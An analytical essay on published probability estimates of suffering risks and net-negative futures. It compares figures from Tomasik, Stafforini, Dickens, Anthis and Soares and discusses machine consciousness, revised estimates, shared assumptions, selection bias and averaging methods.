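| Capable machines | By-product suffering in machines | Digital minds designed to be happy | Likely effect on the chance of a net-negative future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot feel | none | impossible | unclear, since only humans, animals and any aliens would count |
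| Feel only if someone designs them to | rare | possible | lower |
| Usually feel | possible on a huge scale | possible | higher, unless most of them are happy |

If machines cannot feel, the probabilities of added suffering and of astronomical suffering should both fall, but the probability of a net-negative future might not. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect the happiness of minds designed for bliss to outweigh the suffering of digital workers, and without machine consciousness neither the happiness nor the suffering would exist. The future might then contain mostly contented people and a great many wild animals. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, whether that kind of future is positive or negative depends on how much small animals count.

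Tomasik's 70% is among the most sensitive figures. He doesn't break it down, but suppose that colonization has an 85% chance of adding suffering if capable machines usually feel and a 40% chance if they don't. Someone who put the chance that they do at 67% would get:

(0.67 × 85%) + (0.33 × 40%) = 70%.

At 25%, the lower of Soares's figures for aliens, the result would be 51%. With these invented inputs, a person could go from Tomasik's confidence to near indifference by changing only their view of machines.

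Soares's figures would move the other way. He assumes that most of what a misaligned AI builds would feel nothing, which is why his estimate for that case is under 0.5%. Even a little suffering would make a mostly lifeless universe worse than an empty one. The LessWrong commenter's 30%, by contrast, would fall almost to zero if humanlike programs could not feel.

Soares's figure for humans without superintelligence also depends on whether aliens are conscious. He expects both the best and the worst alien futures to come from conscious species. As a rough illustration, if 30% of advanced aliens are conscious and they account for all of his 5.4% chance of an alien dystopia, the chance for a conscious species is 18%. If every advanced species were conscious, the evolved aliens' contribution would rise from 2.7% to 9%, and his total from 3% to a little over 9%. The chance of a wonderful alien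 future would presumably rise too.

The two questions of fact are also connected. If feeling turns out to be useful for planning or learning, digital workers will be more likely to suffer and harder to spare, and West's argument from laziness will become a reason to expect more suffering, not less. But Anthis suggests that beings able to feel may also tend to be able to act, in which case they could escape bad situations or bargain for better ones. The worst combination would be a vast number of simple minds that could suffer but were too weak to do anything about it, much like the animals on factory farms.

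It is harder to say what evidence would settle whether machines feel. A machine's claim to be in pain would be weak evidence if the machine had learned to talk from human writing. A theory of consciousness that made correct and surprising predictions about people and animals would help more, especially if engineers could then test whether machines without the features it identified could plan and learn just as well. If such machines performed badly, that would support Tomasik's guess that consciousness is useful. If they did equally well and cost no more, that would support Soares's view and the hope that people will not need to make their machines suffer.

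Anthis thinks that even with such results, people would still have to decide which of the machines' inner workings they cared about. If he is right, two forecasters could agree about every detail of a future AI and still disagree about whether it was an s-risk.

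## How the figures have changed since 2011 and how independent they are

Hardly anyone has published a probability for the same question about future suffering more than once. Tomasik's figure has moved by a percentage point or two, and one of Stafforini's has risen tenfold. Anthis keeps a record of his changes of mind, but it doesn't cover how good the future will be. Listing all the published numbers by date shows bigger swings, but most of them come from people answering different questions.

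### Tomasik's steady figure

Tomasik wrote his essay on astronomical suffering in December 2011, made major changes in 2012 and 2013, and last edited it in July 2019. The 70% in it could date from any of those years. The earliest firm date for the figure is March 2013, when he added a note to a forum post that already contained it. His table of beliefs had 71% when Stafforini copied it in 2015 and 72% when Dickens copied it in September 2020. *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions* still gives 72%.

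He has also reworded the claim, from "will cause net suffering" to "will cause more suffering than it prevents". He says he meant the same thing all along, so the change from 71% to 72% is a real revision, though a tiny one. Several of his other answers about suffering moved much further:

| Claim | 2015 | Current table |
|---|---|---|
| Human-inspired space colonization adds suffering | 71% | 72% |
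| Human-controlled AGI means less suffering than uncontrolled AGI (reworded) | 65% | 52% |
| Climate change adds suffering | 60% | 50% |
| The effective-altruism movement reduces far-future suffering (reworded) | 60% | 50% |
| Electing more liberal politicians reduces far-future suffering | 57% | 52% |
| Faster technological innovation adds far-future suffering | 55% | 50% |
| Faster economic growth adds far-future suffering | 43% | 47% |

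The last six all moved towards 50%, as one would expect given Tomasik's growing doubt that anyone can predict long-run effects. The colonization figure didn't. He also raised his probability that complex life is very rare from 50% to 67%, and cut his probability for an AI design close to coherent extrapolated volition from 5% to 0.5%. Both changes should make colonization look slightly worse to him, because aliens would be less likely to take humanity's place and a humane AI would be less likely to be in control. These changes may have offset the effect of his growing doubt on the colonization figure, or he may never have recalculated it.

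His practical advice was less stable than his number. In the forum post, he argued that people who want to reduce suffering need not oppose efforts to prevent global disasters, because a civilization that had lived through one might be crueler when it colonized space. He tested this with a rough calculation about nuclear war. He scored good colonization as +1 and bad colonization as −1, so with a 70% chance of bad colonization the average was 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4. Preventing nuclear war then had two effects:

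- It removed a 0.4% chance that nuclear winter would halt technology for good, which made colonization more likely. This was worth −0.4 × 0.004, or −0.0016.
- It removed a 16% chance of a war that humanity would survive but that would make a colonized future 5% worse. With a 20% chance of colonization, this was worth 0.16 × 0.05 × 0.2, or +0.0016.

He admitted that he had chosen the inputs to make the effects cancel. If he had started from 60% instead of 70%, the harm would have been 0.0008 and preventing the war would have come out as good, whereas at 80% it would have come out as bad. In the March 2013 note, he wrote that he had become less convinced by the argument and more worried that reducing extinction risk adds suffering, but he left the 70% unchanged.

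In a September 2020 comment on Dickens's essay, Tomasik gave a "slightly lower than 50% chance" that colonization would create more suffering than happiness, as a typical classical utilitarian would measure them. This figure answers the question about a net-negative future (c), which his table doesn't cover, so it isn't a revision of the table's figures. He starts from about 50% because he can't tell whether a random collection of minds would contain more happiness or more suffering. Some futures might be altruistic, or equal enough that ordinary selfishness would produce a surplus of happiness. In others, a powerful few might oppress everyone else, as they often have in history. He added that very good futures are plausibly more likely than very bad ones, which could make the average outcome better than the near-even odds suggest.

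This comment allows a fair comparison with Stafforini, because he and Tomasik understand the question in the same way. Tomasik puts the probability that suffering would outweigh happiness at just under 50%, and Stafforini puts it at 10%.

### Stafforini's tenfold rise

Stafforini gave a probability of 1% in 2015. Dickens quoted the figure on 3 September 2020 and remarked that Stafforini had a strong forecasting record and ranked 16th on Metaculus at the time. Two days later, Stafforini replied that he would put very little weight on his 2015 answers and no longer endorsed either the 1% or the 99% he had given for colonization simply increasing suffering. By November, he had raised the 1% to 10%.

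Stafforini has not published a reason for the increase. He stands by most of his comments from 2015, so he seems to still accept the argument, but with less confidence.

A consistent forecaster at 1% should have thought such a change unlikely, because the chance of later reaching 10% can be at most one in ten. If he had seen a 50% chance that more thought would take him to 10%, his expected future estimate would have been at least 5%, and that should already have been his estimate. Stafforini's change may have been one of those unlikely cases, but it is more likely that 1% was too low for what he already knew. He had also given 1% to modal realism, the view that every possible world exists. In the same 2015 post, he wrote that on reflection 5–10% seemed more reasonable, and by 2020 he was at 20%.

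Stafforini has withdrawn his 99% figure without replacing it, so the 27-point gap between it and Tomasik's 72% depends on a number he no longer stands by. He probably still expects colonization to increase suffering, since in 2020 he thought the effective-altruism movement would increase it by making a populated future more likely.

At least one large change in his list comes mostly from a misreading. In 2015 he gave 10% to the claim that most people in 2100 will regard factory farming as a great evil of the past, and in 2020 he gave it 70%. But he had first read the claim as saying that people would regard it as *the* great evil. In his 2015 comments he put the correct version at about 60%, so his estimate rose by about 10 points.

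In his 2020 list, he also rates how resilient each answer is, meaning how unlikely he is to change it after more thought. He rates the 10% as "highish", the second-highest level. The rating is useful because the 10% alone doesn't show how settled his view is, but it is also a guess, made soon after he had abandoned the previous figure.

### Anthis's log

Anthis has recorded changes to his list since January 2022. His median date for AGI has moved closer four times:

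| Date of change | Old median | New median | Main reason he gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 2062 | 2055 | Some language models explained their reasoning better than he expected |
| February 2023 | 2055 | 2048 | Money and attention poured into AI after ChatGPT |
| November 2024 | 2048 | 2036 | He expected any slump in AI to be milder |
| March 2026 | 2036 | 2032 | No large slowdown had come, and spending kept growing |

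In November 2024 he deliberately moved his figure further than he otherwise would have, because all his earlier changes had gone in the same direction. The bound on Stafforini's 1% rests on the same principle, that people who can predict which way they will change their mind should change it now.

His list has no figure on the quality of the future. The nearest entries are on extinction from AGI and on artificial consciousness. The log shows no change to either, but that doesn't prove he reconsidered them and decided they were still right. The log also shows no change to his median date for animal farming shrinking to less than a tenth of its size, which is 2068. That date used to fall six years after his median for AGI, and it now falls 36 years after. He is more than 90% confident that technologies like cultured meat will follow very quickly after superintelligence, so one would expect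 the farming date to have moved earlier too. However, he warns that the log may lag behind his views.

He revises his AGI dates in response to things he can observe, such as new models and investment. Nobody has linked a change in an s-risk figure to that kind of observation. The clearest case of a figure changing for a stated reason is still when Dickens lowered his probability of dolorium because of an argument from Shulman.

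One suffering-focused writer on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks that if humans or their successors colonize space, a near-utopia is about 40 times less likely than a future with far less happiness, which puts the probability of near-utopia at roughly 2%. The writer says this estimate could rise to perhaps 10% if many countries outlawed factory farming within a few decades, especially for non-economic reasons, or if a major country tightly regulated some AI algorithms for fear of creating sentient minds. Breakthroughs that made most AI safety researchers much more optimistic could also raise it.

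### From space colonization to AI

The early essays were about what would happen if humans or post-humans colonized space. Tomasik discussed uncontrolled AI only as a side case, which he called "mildly likely". In 2016, the Center on Long-Term Risk essay discussed colonization by humans alongside colonization by misaligned AI. By 2022, Soares was defining his scenarios by who builds superintelligence and whether they align it.

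Tomasik's 70% and Soares's figure of under 0.5% answer different questions, so the gap between them does not show that pessimism collapsed within a decade. Tomasik's figure is the probability of added suffering given human-inspired colonization, while Soares's is the probability of a net-negative future given misaligned AI. Neither has published an answer to the other's question that would show a trend.

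Nor is it obvious which way progress in AI should push the figures. Suppose two people both give human-led expansion a 10% chance of turning out net-negative. Ana gives expansion by a misaligned AI a 1% chance, because she expects it to build lifeless things. Ben gives it 30%, as the LessWrong commenter did. Both then raise their probability that a misaligned AI will lead the expansion from 20% to 60%:

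| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | (0.8 × 10%) + (0.2 × 1%) = 8.2% | (0.4 × 10%) + (0.6 × 1%) = 4.6% |
| Ben | (0.8 × 10%) + (0.2 × 30%) = 14% | (0.4 × 10%) + (0.6 × 30%) = 22% |

The same bad news about AI makes Ana less worried about a net-negative future and Ben more worried, although neither has changed their mind about what a misaligned AI would do.

### Shared questions and borrowed answers

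Several of the published lists derive from Tomasik's. Stafforini copied it in 2015, and Dickens answered the same questions in the comments about two years later. Rice copied the list again in *Summary of my beliefs*, using Tomasik's newer wording. Anthis says that Tomasik's and Stafforini's lists partly inspired his own. In 2020, Dickens knew of no public predictions about disappointing futures other than Tomasik's, Stafforini's and his own.

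Stafforini hid Tomasik's answers while he filled in his own, so his friend's numbers couldn't influence his. But he also thanks Tomasik for valuable discussion, so the two had talked about at least some of these subjects, and hiding the answers couldn't remove the effect of having heard the same arguments.

The later lists copied the original questions, including their faults. Dickens misread "net suffering" in the same way as Stafforini. The man who chose the questions in 2015 included no row for the probability of astronomical suffering (b) or a near-worst future (d), so the later lists have none either, which is part of the reason these probabilities are so hard to find.

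Some people also adjust their answers towards what others think. The LessWrong commenter who gave a 30% chance of weak dystopia from misaligned AI had been nearer 50% before taking other people's views into account. The forum writer who put near-utopia at 40 to 1 against had privately thought it more like 100 to 1, but adjusted the odds to allow for other people's optimism.

Adjusting an estimate toward other people's views is often reasonable. Tomasik says he is confident in one interpretation of quantum mechanics mainly because almost everyone he knows of who has written about it accepts it. But this adjustment skews the result when someone later combines the answers. Suppose the commenter's own view was 50% and everyone else's was close to zero. Moving to 30% means giving the others 40% of the weight. A reader who then averages the 30% with Soares's near-zero figure counts the optimists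 twice and gets about 15%, whereas averaging the original views would give about 25%.

Rice's version of the list has one column for people's "inside view" probabilities and another for their probabilities after a "social update". Rice has left both blank. If people filled them in, readers could solve the problem of estimates influencing each other by combining only the inside views.

These writers borrow arguments from one another as well as numbers. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay credits Tomasik with essentially coining the term for suffering risks and refers readers to his essay for an overview of how they might arise, so the two essays shouldn't count as having identified the same dangers independently. Writers also influence each other across camps. When Tomasik considers giving less weight to tiny animals, he cites Shulman, who criticized Dickens's pessimistic inputs.

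### When a shared assumption is wrong

Even people who have never met can make the same mistake. Four assumptions recur in the reasoning behind the figures:

- **Large-scale expansion.** Many figures take this as given. Those who have estimated it disagree, with the chance of colonizing the whole galaxy at 50% for Tomasik, 20% for Dickens and 15% for Stafforini.
- **Digital minds that can feel.** Tomasik needs them for most of the suffering he expects, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz need them for most of the happiness.
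- **Suffering that grows with computing power.** This is why Tomasik expects even kind colonists to add suffering.
- **No recovery from a bad start.** If a civilization began badly but put things right within the first 1% of its existence, it could still have caused astronomical suffering, but its future as a whole would probably not be net-negative.

To see what a shared assumption does, imagine that three people estimate the chance of astronomical suffering. Each thinks there is a 50% chance of large-scale expansion, a 50% chance that machines can feel, and a 40% chance that vast numbers of them suffer if both are true:

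0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 10%.

A newspaper could report that three researchers had each arrived at 10%. Then someone shows that the chance of machines being able to feel is only 10%. All three estimates fall together:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 2%.

The three researchers had all used the same guess for the middle number, so their agreement was no evidence that the guess was right.

Three independent pieces of evidence would have justified a much higher probability than any one of them. Suppose each researcher started at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and separately found evidence that raised the estimate to 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 11, so all three together multiply them by 1,331, giving odds of about 13 to 1, or a probability of 93%. If all three researchers had found the same piece of evidence, the right answer would still be 10%. Three matching figures of 10% could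 therefore justify anything from 10% to 93% in this example, depending on how much of the evidence behind them is shared.

The published s-risk figures rest mostly on shared evidence. They come from a small group of people who have read the same essays and made almost no observations that bear on the question.

Asking more people helps less than one might hope. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of r, then n forecasters are worth about

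n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, three forecasters are worth 1.5 and a hundred are worth just under two.

### Who publishes a number

People who think s-risks are absurd rarely publish a probability for them. Suppose 100 people have considered the question, and 90 say 1% while 10 say 40%, for an average of 4.9%. If five of the people who said 40% publish their figure and only three of those who said 1% do, the published average is about 25%. That is about five times the average for all 100 people, even though nobody lied or made a mistake.

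Selection could also work the other way. Someone who thinks hellish futures are likely may keep quiet about it. Some people with low estimates publish them because they work on preserving humanity and have been challenged to defend that work. Nobody knows how many unpublished estimates there are or how high they are.

There is a little evidence about people outside these circles. In a comment on Dickens's essay, Stefan Schubert described a study in which he and his colleagues asked participants how good the world would become if humanity survived for a very long time. The average answer was 4.48 on a scale where 4 meant about as good as today and 7 meant much better. This suggests that the very high ratios of happiness to suffering that some effective altruists give in private are unusual too, although the answers aren't probabilities and most participants had presumably never thought about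 digital minds.

### Biases in both directions

The Center on Long-Term Risk essay argues that ordinary motives lead people to neglect s-risks. Working towards a utopia is inspiring, while thinking about vast suffering every day is demotivating and can lead to depression. Preventing extinction also protects one's own life and family, but most victims of an s-risk would be distant. Many would also have strange or small minds that are hard to sympathize with.

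This argument better explains why few people work on the problem than why their estimates would be too low. A person can find a subject too depressing to work on and still judge its probability correctly. The argument is more convincing when applied to people who have never considered the subject and so leave terrible futures out of their forecasts.

The people who do work on it have their own biases. Someone who spends years describing ways that machines might suffer will find them easy to imagine, which can make them seem more likely. Tomasik has remarked that many of the suffering-focused people he knows have been through severe trauma or depression, and he doubts that this is a coincidence. Such experience may teach a person how bad suffering can be, but it is little evidence of how much suffering a distant civilization will contain. There is also a professional interest, because an organization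 founded to reduce s-risks would struggle to justify itself if it concluded that they were negligible. An organization founded to prevent extinction would have the same problem if it decided that the future was not worth having.

Tomasik raised this kind of worry about himself. At the end of his forum post, he hoped he had not reached his conclusion through wishful thinking, since it let him stay on good terms with people who favoured space colonization. He retreated from that conclusion in a later note.

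There is no reason to expect the optimists' and pessimists' biases to be the same size, so they may not cancel out.

### What an average can do

Averaging works well when people make separate mistakes. If one forecaster misreads a row and another is in a gloomy mood, their errors will partly cancel. Averaging does not correct a mistake they all share, and it does not make a self-selected group representative.

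Even in the best available case, the result depends on the method. Three people have answered the question of whether suffering would outweigh happiness if humans colonized space: Tomasik with just under 50%, Dickens with 40%, and Stafforini with 10%. (Dickens no longer entirely agrees with his figure and hasn't replaced it.) The simple average treats a move from 1% to 10% as a change of nine points. The geometric mean of the odds, which Bates used for AI catastrophe, treats it as an elevenfold change in the odds. Counting Tomasik as 49%, the results are:

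| Stafforini's answer | Simple average | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (2015) | 30% | 16% |
| 10% (2020) | 33% | 29% |

Stafforini's revision hardly changes the simple average but almost doubles the other one. Before the revision, the same data gave either 30% or 16%, depending on which average was used. The choice of average now matters much less, but only because one person out of three changed an answer he had come to distrust.

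Averaging answers to different questions is worse, because the result isn't the probability of any event. For example, averaging Tomasik's 72% and Stafforini's 10% gives 41%.

Published estimates would be more useful if they included their parts and not just the totals. If three people each reach 10% by multiplying 0.5 by 0.5 by 0.4, a reader who sees those factors can tell that all three share a guess about machine consciousness, ask someone who studies the subject, and put in a better number.
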